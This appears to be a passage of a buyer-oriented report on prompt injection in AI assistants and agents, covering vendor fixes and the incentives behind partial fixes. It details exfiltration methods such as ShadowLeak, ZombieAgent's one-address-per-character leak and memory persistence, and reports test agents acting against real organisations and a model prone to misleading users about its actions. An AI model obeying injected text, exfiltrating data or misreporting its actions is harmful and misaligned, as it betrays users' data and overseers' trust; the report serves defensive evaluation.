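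### The shared weakness and the vendors' own mistakes

In all five products the model followed text written by an outsider, as David C's explanation of prompt injection predicts for any current model. The pattern extends well beyond the large vendors. PromptArmor lists five other products in which it had earlier found leaks through images, including the mail program Superhuman and the writing assistant Writer. OECD's *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration* (2026) records a similar leak in Grafana, a program companies use to monitor their systems. Grafana's maker has since fixed the leak.

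The vendors' safeguards around the model varied much more. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has a tool for opening web pages, as Rovo does, but Anthropic had restricted it to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. Ordinary software enforced this rule, so a hijacked Claude could not simply attach private data to an address the attacker chose. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had found that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site where Claude could spell out the user's name, city and employer through the sequence of links it followed. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and fixed it by removing the tool's ability to follow such links.

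Anthropic's rule was incomplete, but it limited the attacker to a slow method that yielded a few personal details. Rovo had no comparable rule and leaked whole documents. A buyer who changes vendors will still be exposed to prompt injection, but the choice of vendor can greatly affect what an attacker gets and how long a reported flaw stays open.

A buyer cannot tell from these cases how often attacks succeed, because researchers seldom publish their failures. One exception is a public challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, who invited people to email his assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. Willison reports that about 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. The assistant used Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with written rules against obeying emails. The result supports Willison's view that the best models have become much harder to hijack, though it covers only one assistant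 with one secret.

### Failures that need no prompt injection

AI products also fail in ways that have nothing to do with how a model reads text. LiteLLM is a software package that lets programs send requests to many language models, and dozens of frameworks for building agents depend on it. In March 2026, a compromised version was available for three hours on PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python packages. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. The number of victims is probably different, since automated systems can download the same package many times. A company could have been exposed without choosing LiteLLM, because another tool it used included the package.

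Command injection is similar to SQL injection. A program builds an operating-system command from text that an outsider can influence, and the computer runs whatever the outsider has added. In April 2026, flaws of this kind became public in tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. An MCP connection often works by starting a helper program on the user's computer, using a command stored in the product's settings. If an outsider can alter those settings, the product may run the outsider's command with the user's privileges. This can happen even if the model never reads any malicious text, in which case a filter on its input would not detect the attack. The developer has to prevent it in the usual way, by restricting which commands the software will start and who can change them.

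A similar flaw can affect coding assistants that accept settings from a stranger's project. *AI Security News* (2026), a round-up by the video-software company OpusClip, reports that Check Point executed its own code through Claude Code by planting configuration files in a repository.

Some products leave their data unsecured. Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages, had an unsecured database in early 2026 that let anyone take over any agent on the platform, according to OpusClip. The same round-up mentions 506 prompt injections spreading among the agents, so a product can have both an exposed database and a prompt injection problem. Last Week in AI reports that a researcher found 300 million exposed messages from Chat & Ask AI, a chatbot app with more than 50 million users. Both accounts are second-hand, and an exposed database does not prove that a criminal copied it.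 Still, a model's resistance to hostile emails does not protect private conversations that are open to the internet.

The Hacker News describes another example, The Librarian, a personal assistant whose four catalogued flaws could let an attacker reach its maker's administrator console and cloud systems. Anyone assessing an AI product needs to check for long-standing problems with access, updates and suppliers as well as the newer risk of prompt injection.

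### Why new products repeat old mistakes

*2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) concludes that companies' adoption of AI has outpaced their security on practically every measure, based on data from more than 1,200 organisations that use the security company Orca's cloud product. Orca benefits from that conclusion, and its customers are not a random sample of companies, but the finding fits the other evidence. For instance, Trend Micro found that many installations of Ollama, which runs language models on a company's own machines, and of ChromaDB, a database for AI applications, are reachable from the internet. An attacker who exploits one of them could gain control of the whole machine.

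Teams in a hurry build on existing packages and copy common examples, so a flaw in one of them can appear in many unrelated products. Trend Micro expects AI-written software to make this worse. The security company Tenzai found shared weaknesses in code from five AI coding tools: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Replit and Devin. The tools were good at avoiding SQL injection, but they struggled with rules about who may do what, and none of them added a limit on repeated login attempts.

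Those results make sense if the tools have learned to write familiar code safely but tend not to add protections that nobody requested. Preventing SQL injection is part of writing a database query correctly, whereas a login limit is a separate feature, and a product works in a demonstration without one. Human teams under pressure to release also tend to leave out such protections.

Overly broad default permissions are another old mistake, though vendors sometimes dispute this. In January 2026 the security company XM Cyber showed that someone with minimal rights in Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running AI systems, could take over accounts with far greater rights. Google replied that the services were "working as intended". Either way, customers who keep the default permissions bear the risk.

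### Attempts in the wild

Nearly all the attacks described so far were demonstrations that researchers carried out on test accounts to show that theft was possible. In April 2026, Google published the best public measurement of whether criminals are attempting such thefts, based on a search of the web for hidden instructions.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages each month. Software first picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injections. Most of these were articles about prompt injection, so Google then used Gemini to separate suspicious text that fit the page's subject from text that looked out of place, and people checked the results. Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

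The 32% increase has often been quoted without the rest of Google's findings, which are less alarming. Much of what Google found was pranks, requests for AI tools to keep away, and attempts by businesses to get assistants to recommend them. Only a small number of pages tried to steal data, and those attempts were crude. A few others told the assistant to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It also doesn't say how many malicious pages it found, so the 32% could be growth from a very small base. Finally, Google counted instructions on pages without testing whether any assistant had obeyed them.

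However, the method would miss many serious attacks. The archive leaves out most social media and sites that require a login, and it holds no private email, calendar invitations or office documents, which carried the attacks on Copilot and Gemini. An attacker can also show a page's hostile text only to the intended assistant, as Paul did in his test of Claude. An ordinary web archive would have stored only the harmless version. The search therefore gives a fair picture of careless attempts on public pages but little evidence about targeted ones.

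Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own examples from live websites in the same week. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more skilful because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate their work. An accident in July 2026 gave some support to the point about automation. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of models that had internet access and their makers' cyber safeguards switched off, when some of the agents began acting against real people and organisations. According to Willison, one tried to get malicious code into a public software project and planted a prompt injection aimed at other coding agents. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm.

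### Confirmed losses

OWASP, the software-security body, publishes round-ups that include both documented exploits and research that uncovers vulnerabilities (OWASP, 2025), though readers could easily mistake them for lists of losses. OWASP (2026) describes its *GenAI Exploit Round-up Report Q1 2026*, which covers 1 January to 11 April, as a selection that is "not designed to be an exhaustive report". The edition for the second quarter of 2026 has six selected cases. Nobody can calculate a rate of attack from such a list or infer growth from its length.

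SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* highlights cases from the early-2026 edition that have little in common. In one, attackers exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data from Mexican government agencies. They had used Claude and ChatGPT to prepare the intrusion, so the case isn't evidence that an outsider can hijack an assistant. In another, researchers uncovered excessive permissions in Google's Vertex AI.

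The third case is a breach at Mercor, which supplies data for training AI models. SC Media links the breach to the compromised LiteLLM software package. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and there were fears that the breach had exposed information about contractors and several laboratories' training methods. This is the clearest harm from any of the AI product flaws described here. None of the five leaks and hijacks at the start of this section has led to a publicly confirmed theft.

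A larger set of records supports the same conclusion. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases for its 2026 list of the ten main risks in language-model applications, published on 4 August. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), these records counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote among practitioners for three quarters. The vote put prompt injection first, though it would not have made the list on the records alone.

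Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences work. That may be partly true, but the records can't establish it. Google suggests instead that attackers have so far found injection difficult and not worthwhile. Victims may also fail to notice, as with the Copilot attacks. After the attack on Rovo, a user who reopened the chat saw only normal suggestions about tasks. Vulnerability databases mainly record software flaws, so they are a poor guide to how many people have been harmed. According to OpusClip, most AI security incidents still have no CVE number.

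Researchers have proved that the weakness is widespread, and attackers are experimenting with it, but the public record contains few confirmed losses. A buyer with ordinary data may reasonably treat poisoned packages and open databases as more urgent. The small number of confirmed losses should not much reassure a buyer whose assistant can reach valuable secrets or make payments, since a capable thief would prefer a method that leaves no trace.

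### The 73% that nobody can trace

Vendors often fill this gap with a percentage. The most common claim is that 73% of AI systems in use are vulnerable to prompt injection. ENERGENAI, which sells threat detection, was already attributing the figure to OWASP's 2026 list in March, five months before OWASP published the list. Hive Security attributes it to assessments that OWASP supposedly made in 2025. AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report* (2026) attributes it to Cisco, the network-equipment company.

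The attribution to the 2026 list is also implausible because OWASP compiled the list from a vote and a collection of incidents. Those sources can show what practitioners fear and which flaws people have recorded. Measuring the share of deployed products that are vulnerable would require choosing a sample of products and attacking each one.

The security company Knostic sensibly excludes any such statistic that lacks a clear numerator, denominator and period. It rejected a popular claim that 60% of companies had suffered an AI incident in the past year, because the source defined neither the sample nor what counted as an incident. The 73% figure fails the same test, so a buyer should ignore it.

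ENERGENAI also reports that 138 of 143 products protected by lists of forbidden words could be bypassed, a result it credits to an autonomous AI analyst. Before using that number, a buyer would need to know how the analyst chose the products and what it counted as a bypass. If "vulnerable" means that some text can make the model disobey its developer, the true share may be close to 100%. If it means that a stranger can extract private data, the share depends on what each product can read and where it can send data, which an opinion survey can't measure.

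## Reading a vendor's fix: what was closed and what was left open

A vendor that announces a fix for a prompt injection flaw may have blocked the text the researcher reported, retrained the model to resist such text, limited the ways data can leave the product, or removed the tool or permission the attack relied on. Any of these can stop the published attack, so a buyer who sees the old demonstration fail still doesn't know how much of the flaw the vendor has closed.

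### Four kinds of fix

Blocking the reported text is quick but leaves the most open, because an attacker can word the same request differently. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested agents that had a secret to protect and read content that an attacker controlled. Plain requests for the secret never worked. When the requests were reworded to look like part of the task, the agents leaked the secret in about 32% of trials, despite written orders to keep it confidential. Without those orders the figure was 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

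Retraining protects against a wider range of attacks, since a model can learn to resist wordings it has never seen. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how automated attacks help the company find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent. Even after retraining, some wordings will probably still get through.

Narrowing the way out gives a hijacked model fewer places to send data. If ordinary software enforces the limit, it works against every wording. What stays open is any permitted destination that an attacker can read, and vendors have repeatedly misjudged which ones those are. Willison describes three examples:

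- Salesforce's agent could load pictures only from listed sites, but the registration of one listed domain had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and showed that data about sales leads reached their server.
- The mail program Superhuman allowed pictures from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form that stores whatever it receives.
- Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, could contact Anthropic's own servers. An attacker with an Anthropic account could make the agent upload the victim's files to that account.

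Salesforce corrected its list and also stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

A fix that removes the exploited capability closes the most routes of attack. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic took this approach to the flaw Ayush Paul found in Claude's web tool. The tool can no longer follow links inside the pages it opens, however an attacker words the instructions. This makes Claude less useful for browsing, and the tool can still open addresses that the user typed or a search returned.

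### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Two attacks on ChatGPT in 2025 show how a vendor can enforce a rule and still leak data. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack on Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report. Users could let it read their Gmail and open web pages. Radware sent an email with hidden instructions to find an employee's details in the mailbox and add them to a web address. When the user asked for research on the day's mail, the agent followed those instructions. It treated a stranger's email as authority to act, and its browsing tool opened an address that the attacker controlled.

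The agent refused Radware's first attempts, including several disguised ones. The successful version got the model to encode the data before making the request, so later checks received only a string that looked meaningless. Radware claims a 100% success rate for this version but doesn't say how many attempts it made.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as they were supplied, so a hijacked model could no longer add private data to the end of an address.

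Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way round OpenAI's new rule. The attacker's email now supplied ready-made web addresses, each standing for one character, and ChatGPT opened them in an order that spelled out the data. ChatGPT never altered an address, so it didn't break the rule. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after Radware reported it on 26 September.

OpenAI's new rule failed to stop a trick that was almost two years old. When OpenAI introduced an earlier check on image URLs in December 2023, Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* immediately reported that data could still leak one character at a time. Nine of the 36 letters and digits got past the check. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) used a similar method and predicted a "cat and mouse game" for as long as ChatGPT could open arbitrary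 URLs. If OpenAI had tested its new rule against the published variants, it would probably have found the gap before Radware did.

ZombieAgent also bypassed an OpenAI rule that barred ChatGPT from using its long-term memory after it had used a connected account, such as Gmail, in the same chat. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and the connected account afterwards. A malicious file could therefore save an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT read an email from the attacker before answering each new message.

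### How much data a choice of addresses can carry

The rule against altering addresses was not enough because the choice among fixed addresses can itself carry information. If a hijacked assistant can open any of n fixed addresses and the attacker can see which one it opens, each request carries up to log₂(n) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Radware's basic set had 37 addresses, covering 26 letters, 10 digits and a mark for spaces, so each request could carry up to about 5.2 bits.

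A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits. Sending it one digit at a time takes six requests, but a more efficient encoding needs only four, because four choices among 37 addresses give about 1.87 million combinations.

| Addresses to choose from | Bits per request | Requests needed for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
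| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 |

OpenAI's rule reduced the flow of data. A model that can write its own addresses can send a whole paragraph in one request, while a model that must choose among 37 addresses would be slow to leak a long document. But many valuable secrets are short. Whether a merger will go ahead is a single bit, which the model can reveal by choosing between two addresses.

The total that can leak is the number of requests multiplied by the bits each one carries, which depends on how many destinations there are to choose from, so a defender has to limit both requests and destinations. Checking how an address is spelled limits neither. In 2024 ChatGPT could open only 10 addresses per prompt, but with 37 addresses to choose from, that still allowed 52 bits to leak, enough for two login codes. The limit also reset with the next prompt.

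Embrace The Red has suggested forbidding the assistant to open the same address twice. This would help against long leaks, because 37 addresses could then carry only about 145 bits, however long the session lasted. It would do little to protect a login code, since there are still about 1.59 million ways to open four different addresses in order. An attacker can also supply a longer list, and Radware had already used separate addresses for each position in the text. All these figures are upper limits, and lost or out-of-order requests reduce the amount leaked.

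OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a stronger check, under which ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if OpenAI's web crawler has already found that exact address in public. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address newly created to contain a user's secret should not be in its index. For any other address, ChatGPT either looks for a different site or warns the user before opening it. OpenAI preferred this to a list of trusted sites partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor somewhere else.

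This check still lets an attacker choose among addresses that the crawler has found. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that the owner of a large website probably has 36 indexed pages already, and could use thousands. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its paper. Embrace The Red still considers the check a significant improvement, and OpenAI is right to claim only that it prevents quiet leaks through the address itself, not that it makes web pages trustworthy.

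A company that sets up its own assistant can often restrict it further, because the assistant may need to reach only a few destinations. If no outsider can see the requests that arrive at any of them, the attacker learns nothing from which one the assistant contacts.

### The patches to Comet

Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has an agent that can act in accounts where the user is logged in. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, reported that a web page could take control of it by indirect prompt injection. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar agent. Their timeline, which Swipe Insight reproduces, shows how two patches in turn fell short:

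- On 25 July 2025 Brave found the flaw and reported it.
- On 27 July Perplexity put a first fix in place.
- On 28 July Brave found the fix incomplete and sent more details.
- On 13 August the flaw appeared to be patched.
- On 20 August Brave published its findings. Further testing then showed that the protection was still incomplete, and Brave reported the flaw again.

In October, according to PPC Land, Brave published another attack, in which a screenshot contained text too faint for a person to notice. Comet extracted the text and, as in the earlier attack, passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. Willison noted that Brave's post did not make clear whether Perplexity had fixed this flaw.

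Perplexity had outside auditors test Comet. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the auditors made the agent collect a user's Gmail messages and send them to an outside address. Perplexity's security lead credited the review with helping to close these gaps before launch. Brave's findings suggest that the fixes left other gaps open.

### When the vendor declines to fix a flaw

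Some reports end without a fix because the vendor doesn't consider the finding its responsibility. In February 2026 the security company LayerX described an attack on Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Claude to other programs on a user's computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* explains that the add-ons run with the user's full privileges and without a sandbox. The researchers asked Claude to check their latest calendar events and take care of them. Claude found instructions in one event and, because no safeguard prevented it, followed them by using another add-on to run the attacker's code.

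Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the attacks it commits to defending against. It described the feature as a local development tool whose users choose what to install and which permissions to grant. A spokesperson added that a victim must have deliberately installed the add-ons and allowed them to run without asking for permission. Anthropic advises the same caution as with any third-party software.

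Anthropic has a point about the user's choices, and LayerX itself assigned the maximum severity score of 10.0. But a user who lets Claude run code has not given the same permission to everyone who can send them a calendar invitation. The add-ons come from Anthropic's own marketplace and install with one click, so some users may not think of them as development tools. LayerX's Roy Paz called for a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who must secure each part. Until one exists, a customer who receives such a reply should assume they bear the risk and require approval before the assistant runs anything.

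A reply of "intended behaviour" can be harder to interpret. According to Willison, Google gave that answer to a researcher who reported that its coding tool Antigravity could leak data through pictures. Yet Google's public page for the tool listed data leaks through prompt injection as "known issues" that it was working to fix. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* adds that Antigravity still had flaws its author had reported in May 2025 to Windsurf, whose code Google later licensed for the tool.

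Bounty programmes can also cause confusion. Google's programme for AI products excludes prompt injections, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. This rule determines what Google will pay for, but an excluded flaw can still be dangerous. A buyer should ask whether "out of scope" means that the vendor won't pay for the report or that it won't fix the flaw.

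### Fixes that customers cannot check

ShadowLeak sent data from OpenAI's servers to the attacker. The traffic never crossed the customer's network, so the customer's security tools could not have detected it. OpenAI made the fix on the same servers, so customers could not inspect it and had no update to install or version number to compare.

Some defences are easier to inspect than others. Anyone can read the list of permitted image sites that a web page sends to the browser, but the address check that OpenAI introduced in 2023 applied unpublished rules on the company's servers. Embrace The Red found that the check accepted one address and rejected another that differed by a single letter, for no apparent reason. At first, the check also covered only the web version, which left the iPhone app exposed.

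If a customer repeats the published attack and it fails, that is weak evidence that the vendor has fixed the flaw. In *The Framing Gap*, the ChatGPT product resisted all 48 valid trials, while the model that developers can call directly leaked in up to 100% of trials. The researchers couldn't see inside the product, so they did not try to explain what protected it. A customer can't see inside it either, and so can't tell whether a firm limit stopped the attack or a filter happened to recognise the text.

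Customers who run the software themselves can at least check its version, but this helps only if someone tells them which versions are unsafe. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Aonan Guan stole access keys through coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub. All three companies paid him, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, though Anthropic added to the security notes in its documentation. Programs that scan for known flaws rely on CVE numbers, so a customer with an old version might never get a warning.

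A more useful notice separates finished repairs from unfinished ones. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day*, about an attack on Claude that combined several flaws, states that Anthropic had fixed the prompt injection but was still working on the other issues. Until those are fixed, a customer can, for example, disconnect sensitive accounts.

### Questions to ask after a fix

A vendor should be able to answer most of these questions without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

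- Did you block the text, retrain the model, narrow the way out or remove a capability? Which part of the fix still works if the model obeys the attacker?
- Who tested rewordings, other file types and previously published variants, and did the original researcher retest the final version?
- Where can the product still send data without a person's approval? Can an outsider read what arrives there, and how many requests can the product make in a session?
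- Does the fix cover the web version, the phone and desktop apps, and every feature that can open an address?
- Which reported problems remain open, and which have you decided not to fix? What should we switch off in the meantime?
- Which versions and dates did the flaw affect, and do you have logs that would show whether anyone used it against us?

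## Why vendors present partial fixes as solutions

A vendor who answered those questions fully would usually have to admit that some attacks still get through. OpenAI has publicly admitted this more than once, yet it also advertises its agents as able to take on almost any task. Dishonesty could explain this discrepancy, but so could several ordinary pressures that honest companies also face.

### Buyers cannot see how secure a product is

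In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain how a market can lose its best products when sellers know their quality and buyers don't. *Why Information Security is Hard*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, illustrates this with a market of 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come up for sale, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

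Anderson used this model to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. In a later paper, he and Tyler Moore observed that users who can't judge quality might as well buy a $10 antivirus program as a better one for $20 (quoted in TaoSecurity, *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007).

The same could happen to mail assistants. Suppose a secure one is worth $30 a month per user to a company and costs its maker $22 to provide, while an insecure one is worth $10 and costs $6. If half the products on offer are secure and the company can't tell which, it will pay at most the average value, $20. The maker of the secure assistant then loses at least $2 a month on every user, and either leaves the market or stops spending on security. The company comes to expect an insecure product and pays no more than $10.

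But the result depends on the mix of products. If a share q of them is secure, the company will pay up to 10 + 20q dollars, which covers the $22 once q reaches 0.6. So a market where most products are already secure can stay that way.

*A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) describes Secustick, a memory stick whose maker claimed that it erased itself after too many wrong passwords and that French intelligence had approved it. The website Tweakers.net found that the stick had no self-destruct feature and didn't even encrypt the data. Schneier admitted that he couldn't tell whether a rival stick was better, since the makers all advertised the same things. Secure products also take longer to design and test, and they usually have fewer features. He thought this had decided the market for firewalls, programs that filter network traffic. More than a hundred once competed, and the winners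 were easy to set up and didn't annoy people.

Customers can't inspect the fixes to a language-model product that runs on the vendor's servers, so a vendor with weak defences can write "protected against prompt injection" as easily as one with strong defences. A vendor that admits some attacks will succeed may look worse than a rival that doesn't, even if the rival's product is less secure.

Some older evidence suggests that buyers are this poorly informed. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) quotes a study that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned from the research firm Forrester. Nearly every company in the study rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their security incidents varied widely.

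A reader of Schneier's essay objected that a used-car seller makes one sale and disappears, while a software company wants its customers to come back. Reputation should therefore matter more to a vendor selling an assistant by subscription. But a failure hurts the vendor's reputation only if customers notice it, and the victims of the attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT probably would not have noticed anything.

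Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, raised the more serious objection that sellers don't know how secure their products are either. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but nobody can test it against the burglar who will actually come, because burglars look for whatever the test missed. Grigg argued that companies copy one another's "best practices" because both buyers and sellers are guessing. Shostack, whose question about how buyers could recognise good security had prompted Grigg's essay, holds that sellers still know much more than buyers. Sellers know how much testing they did, whether their engineers are complaining and which bug reports have come in, while the customer has a data sheet from a trade show.

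Vendors seem to know more than buyers about how vulnerable their products are to prompt injection, but not enough to guarantee security. OpenAI can't know what attack someone will invent next year. But it can run automated attacks on its own agent while reading the agent's reasoning, which it doesn't disclose to outside users. A buyer can't reasonably ask for a guarantee, but can ask for the vendor's test results and unresolved bug reports.

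### The features that create the exposure also sell the product

If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, a vendor can either restrict what its product reads and does, or sell the wider access that customers are mostly paying for, with partial defences.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the launch page for its web browser, described a browser that could remember the sites a user had visited and an agent mode that could order groceries and book appointments. OpenAI invited new users to import their saved passwords. Further down the page, it suggested running the agent in "logged-out mode", without access to the user's accounts, to limit what an attacker could reach. The advice is sound, but a user who always followed it would lose much of what made the agent attractive.

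OpenAI closed its Atlas browser in August 2026 and moved the agent features into ChatGPT. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026), OpenAI closed it because the company was cutting side projects to compete with Anthropic, so the closure isn't evidence that the browser was insecure. At launch, OpenAI listed the Atlas agent's inability to download files as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists downloads and support for logging in to accounts as improvements in the replacement. If the agent itself can start those downloads, OpenAI has dropped a limit that it once presented as protection.

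In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, agents that run all the time and can work with more than 4,000 apps. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* quotes the company's claim that the agents "can do nearly anything" with a computer and browser of their own. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that demand is growing for agents that need little supervision, and that Meta's rival agent, Muse, had drawn millions of downloads that month.

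Anderson described the same pressure in 2001. He thought it was rational for a company to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" in markets where customers gather around an early leader and then find it expensive to switch. Companies sometimes resist this pressure. Business Standard also reports that OpenAI shelved a more powerful version of the model behind Dots the day before launching them, because it was too prone to mislead users about its actions.

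### Customers bear most of the losses

Anderson's best evidence about incentives comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless, and widespread fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. Anderson concluded that problems are likely wherever the party that can protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

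The contract for ChatGPT puts most individual customers in a similar position to the British bank customers. In OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, the company provides its services "as is" and declines to promise that users' content will be secure. It accepts no liability for indirect losses, including lost data, and limits its total liability to $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year, the limit is $240, regardless of how much they lost in an attack.

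OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, add this for Dots and similar features: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Read literally, this could make users responsible for an email that a stranger tricked the agent into sending, though a court might disagree.

Local law can shift some of this burden back to the vendor. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Britain, OpenAI promises consumers "reasonable skill and care" and accepts responsibility for reasonably foreseeable losses. Under these terms, the $100 limit applies only to people who use the service for business. Large companies sign separate agreements and may be able to negotiate better terms.

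Such disclaimers reduce what a vendor loses when it overstates its security, but they can't be the whole explanation. Software companies used them long before language models, and a vendor that is frank about its weaknesses can use the same contract. Comparing what one vendor claims in Europe, where it has greater obligations to consumers, with what it claims elsewhere would be a fairer test.

Some security vendors have begun to offer warranties, which promise customers compensation after an attack instead of disclaiming liability. Woods and Simpson, in *Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products*, examine whether this helps buyers recognise a good product. For example, two vendors might each promise $100,000 to any customer whose data an outsider steals through the assistant. If the more secure product fails one customer in 1,000 each year, the promise costs its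 vendor an average of $100 per customer per year. If the less secure one fails one in 50, the promise costs its vendor $2,000. The less secure vendor could copy its competitor's slogan for free, but it would lose too much money if it copied the warranty.

A vendor might refuse a warranty for an honest reason. One newly discovered injection could work against every customer at once, so all the claims would arrive together. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a product is bad, but it does mean the vendor risks only its reputation.

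### Buyers want something to purchase and record

According to The Record, David C wrote that prompt injection "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance" and that organisations have to manage the risk through careful design and operation. A manager may find that advice unwelcome because it means work, and perhaps telling colleagues that the assistant can't read their mail. Buying a filter is quicker and leaves a record that somebody acted.

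Anderson noticed that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from famous companies, because they are then less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong. Company lawyers praise such decisions as "due diligence". Buyers also like figures that are easy to compare. Schneier complained that magazine reviews ranked firewalls by how much traffic they could handle, and intrusion detectors by how many known attacks were on their lists, though neither figure showed how secure the product was.

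Security companies, like the one that recommended its own filter after finding EchoLeak, have good reason to give such buyers a simple answer. But Anderson, Schneier and Grigg all wrote before these products existed and relied largely on anecdotes about buyers. Their accounts make it plausible that customers reward simple claims, but can't show that a particular vendor exaggerated.

### What OpenAI promised and what it admitted

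OpenAI published its sales claims for Atlas and Dots at about the same time as its warnings about them, so readers can compare the claims directly with the warnings.

| Date and occasion | Promise or goal | Warning or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025, Atlas launch page | A step towards "a true super-assistant" | Safeguards "will not stop every attack" |
| 22 October 2025, post by OpenAI's security chief | An agent that users can eventually trust like a careful colleague | Prompt injection is "a frontier, unsolved security problem" |
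| 22 December 2025, Atlas security update | A browser that becomes more secure with every version | Prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" |
| September 2026, Dots launch; November 2026, service terms | Agents "built to handle everything" | Users must supervise the agents and are responsible for their actions |

OpenAI disclosed the risk on the Atlas launch page, although the warning came after the long description of features. News outlets also covered the December statement, including Fortune (2025) and CyberScoop, in *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*. OpenAI did not claim in any of these statements to have solved prompt injection. At most, it exaggerated how much a customer could safely hand over to the product.

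Many customers may never have read as far as the warning. A commentary by the University of Sydney (2025) described the launch as "glossy marketing" that masked safety risks and shifted the burden of safety onto "unsuspecting consumers". *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) quotes George Chalhoub of University College London, who thought most people who install such browsers don't understand what they are sharing. He pointed out how easy it was to import every password from Chrome and didn't regard that as informed consent.

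The colleague comparison came from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who called it a long-term goal. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) was glad that OpenAI had openly called the problem unsolved. But he noted that people lend a friend their browser partly because the friend would face consequences for abusing it, while an AI system can't be held to account.

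Willison also tested OpenAI's claim that the agent would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks, unless the user was watching. On a banking site and GitHub, the agent carried on after he switched to another program. One person's test of two sites doesn't show that the feature was broken, particularly as OpenAI had promised it only for "specific" sites. Still, the result is more troubling than a vague slogan, because a customer might have relied on that safeguard when deciding to let the agent into a bank account.

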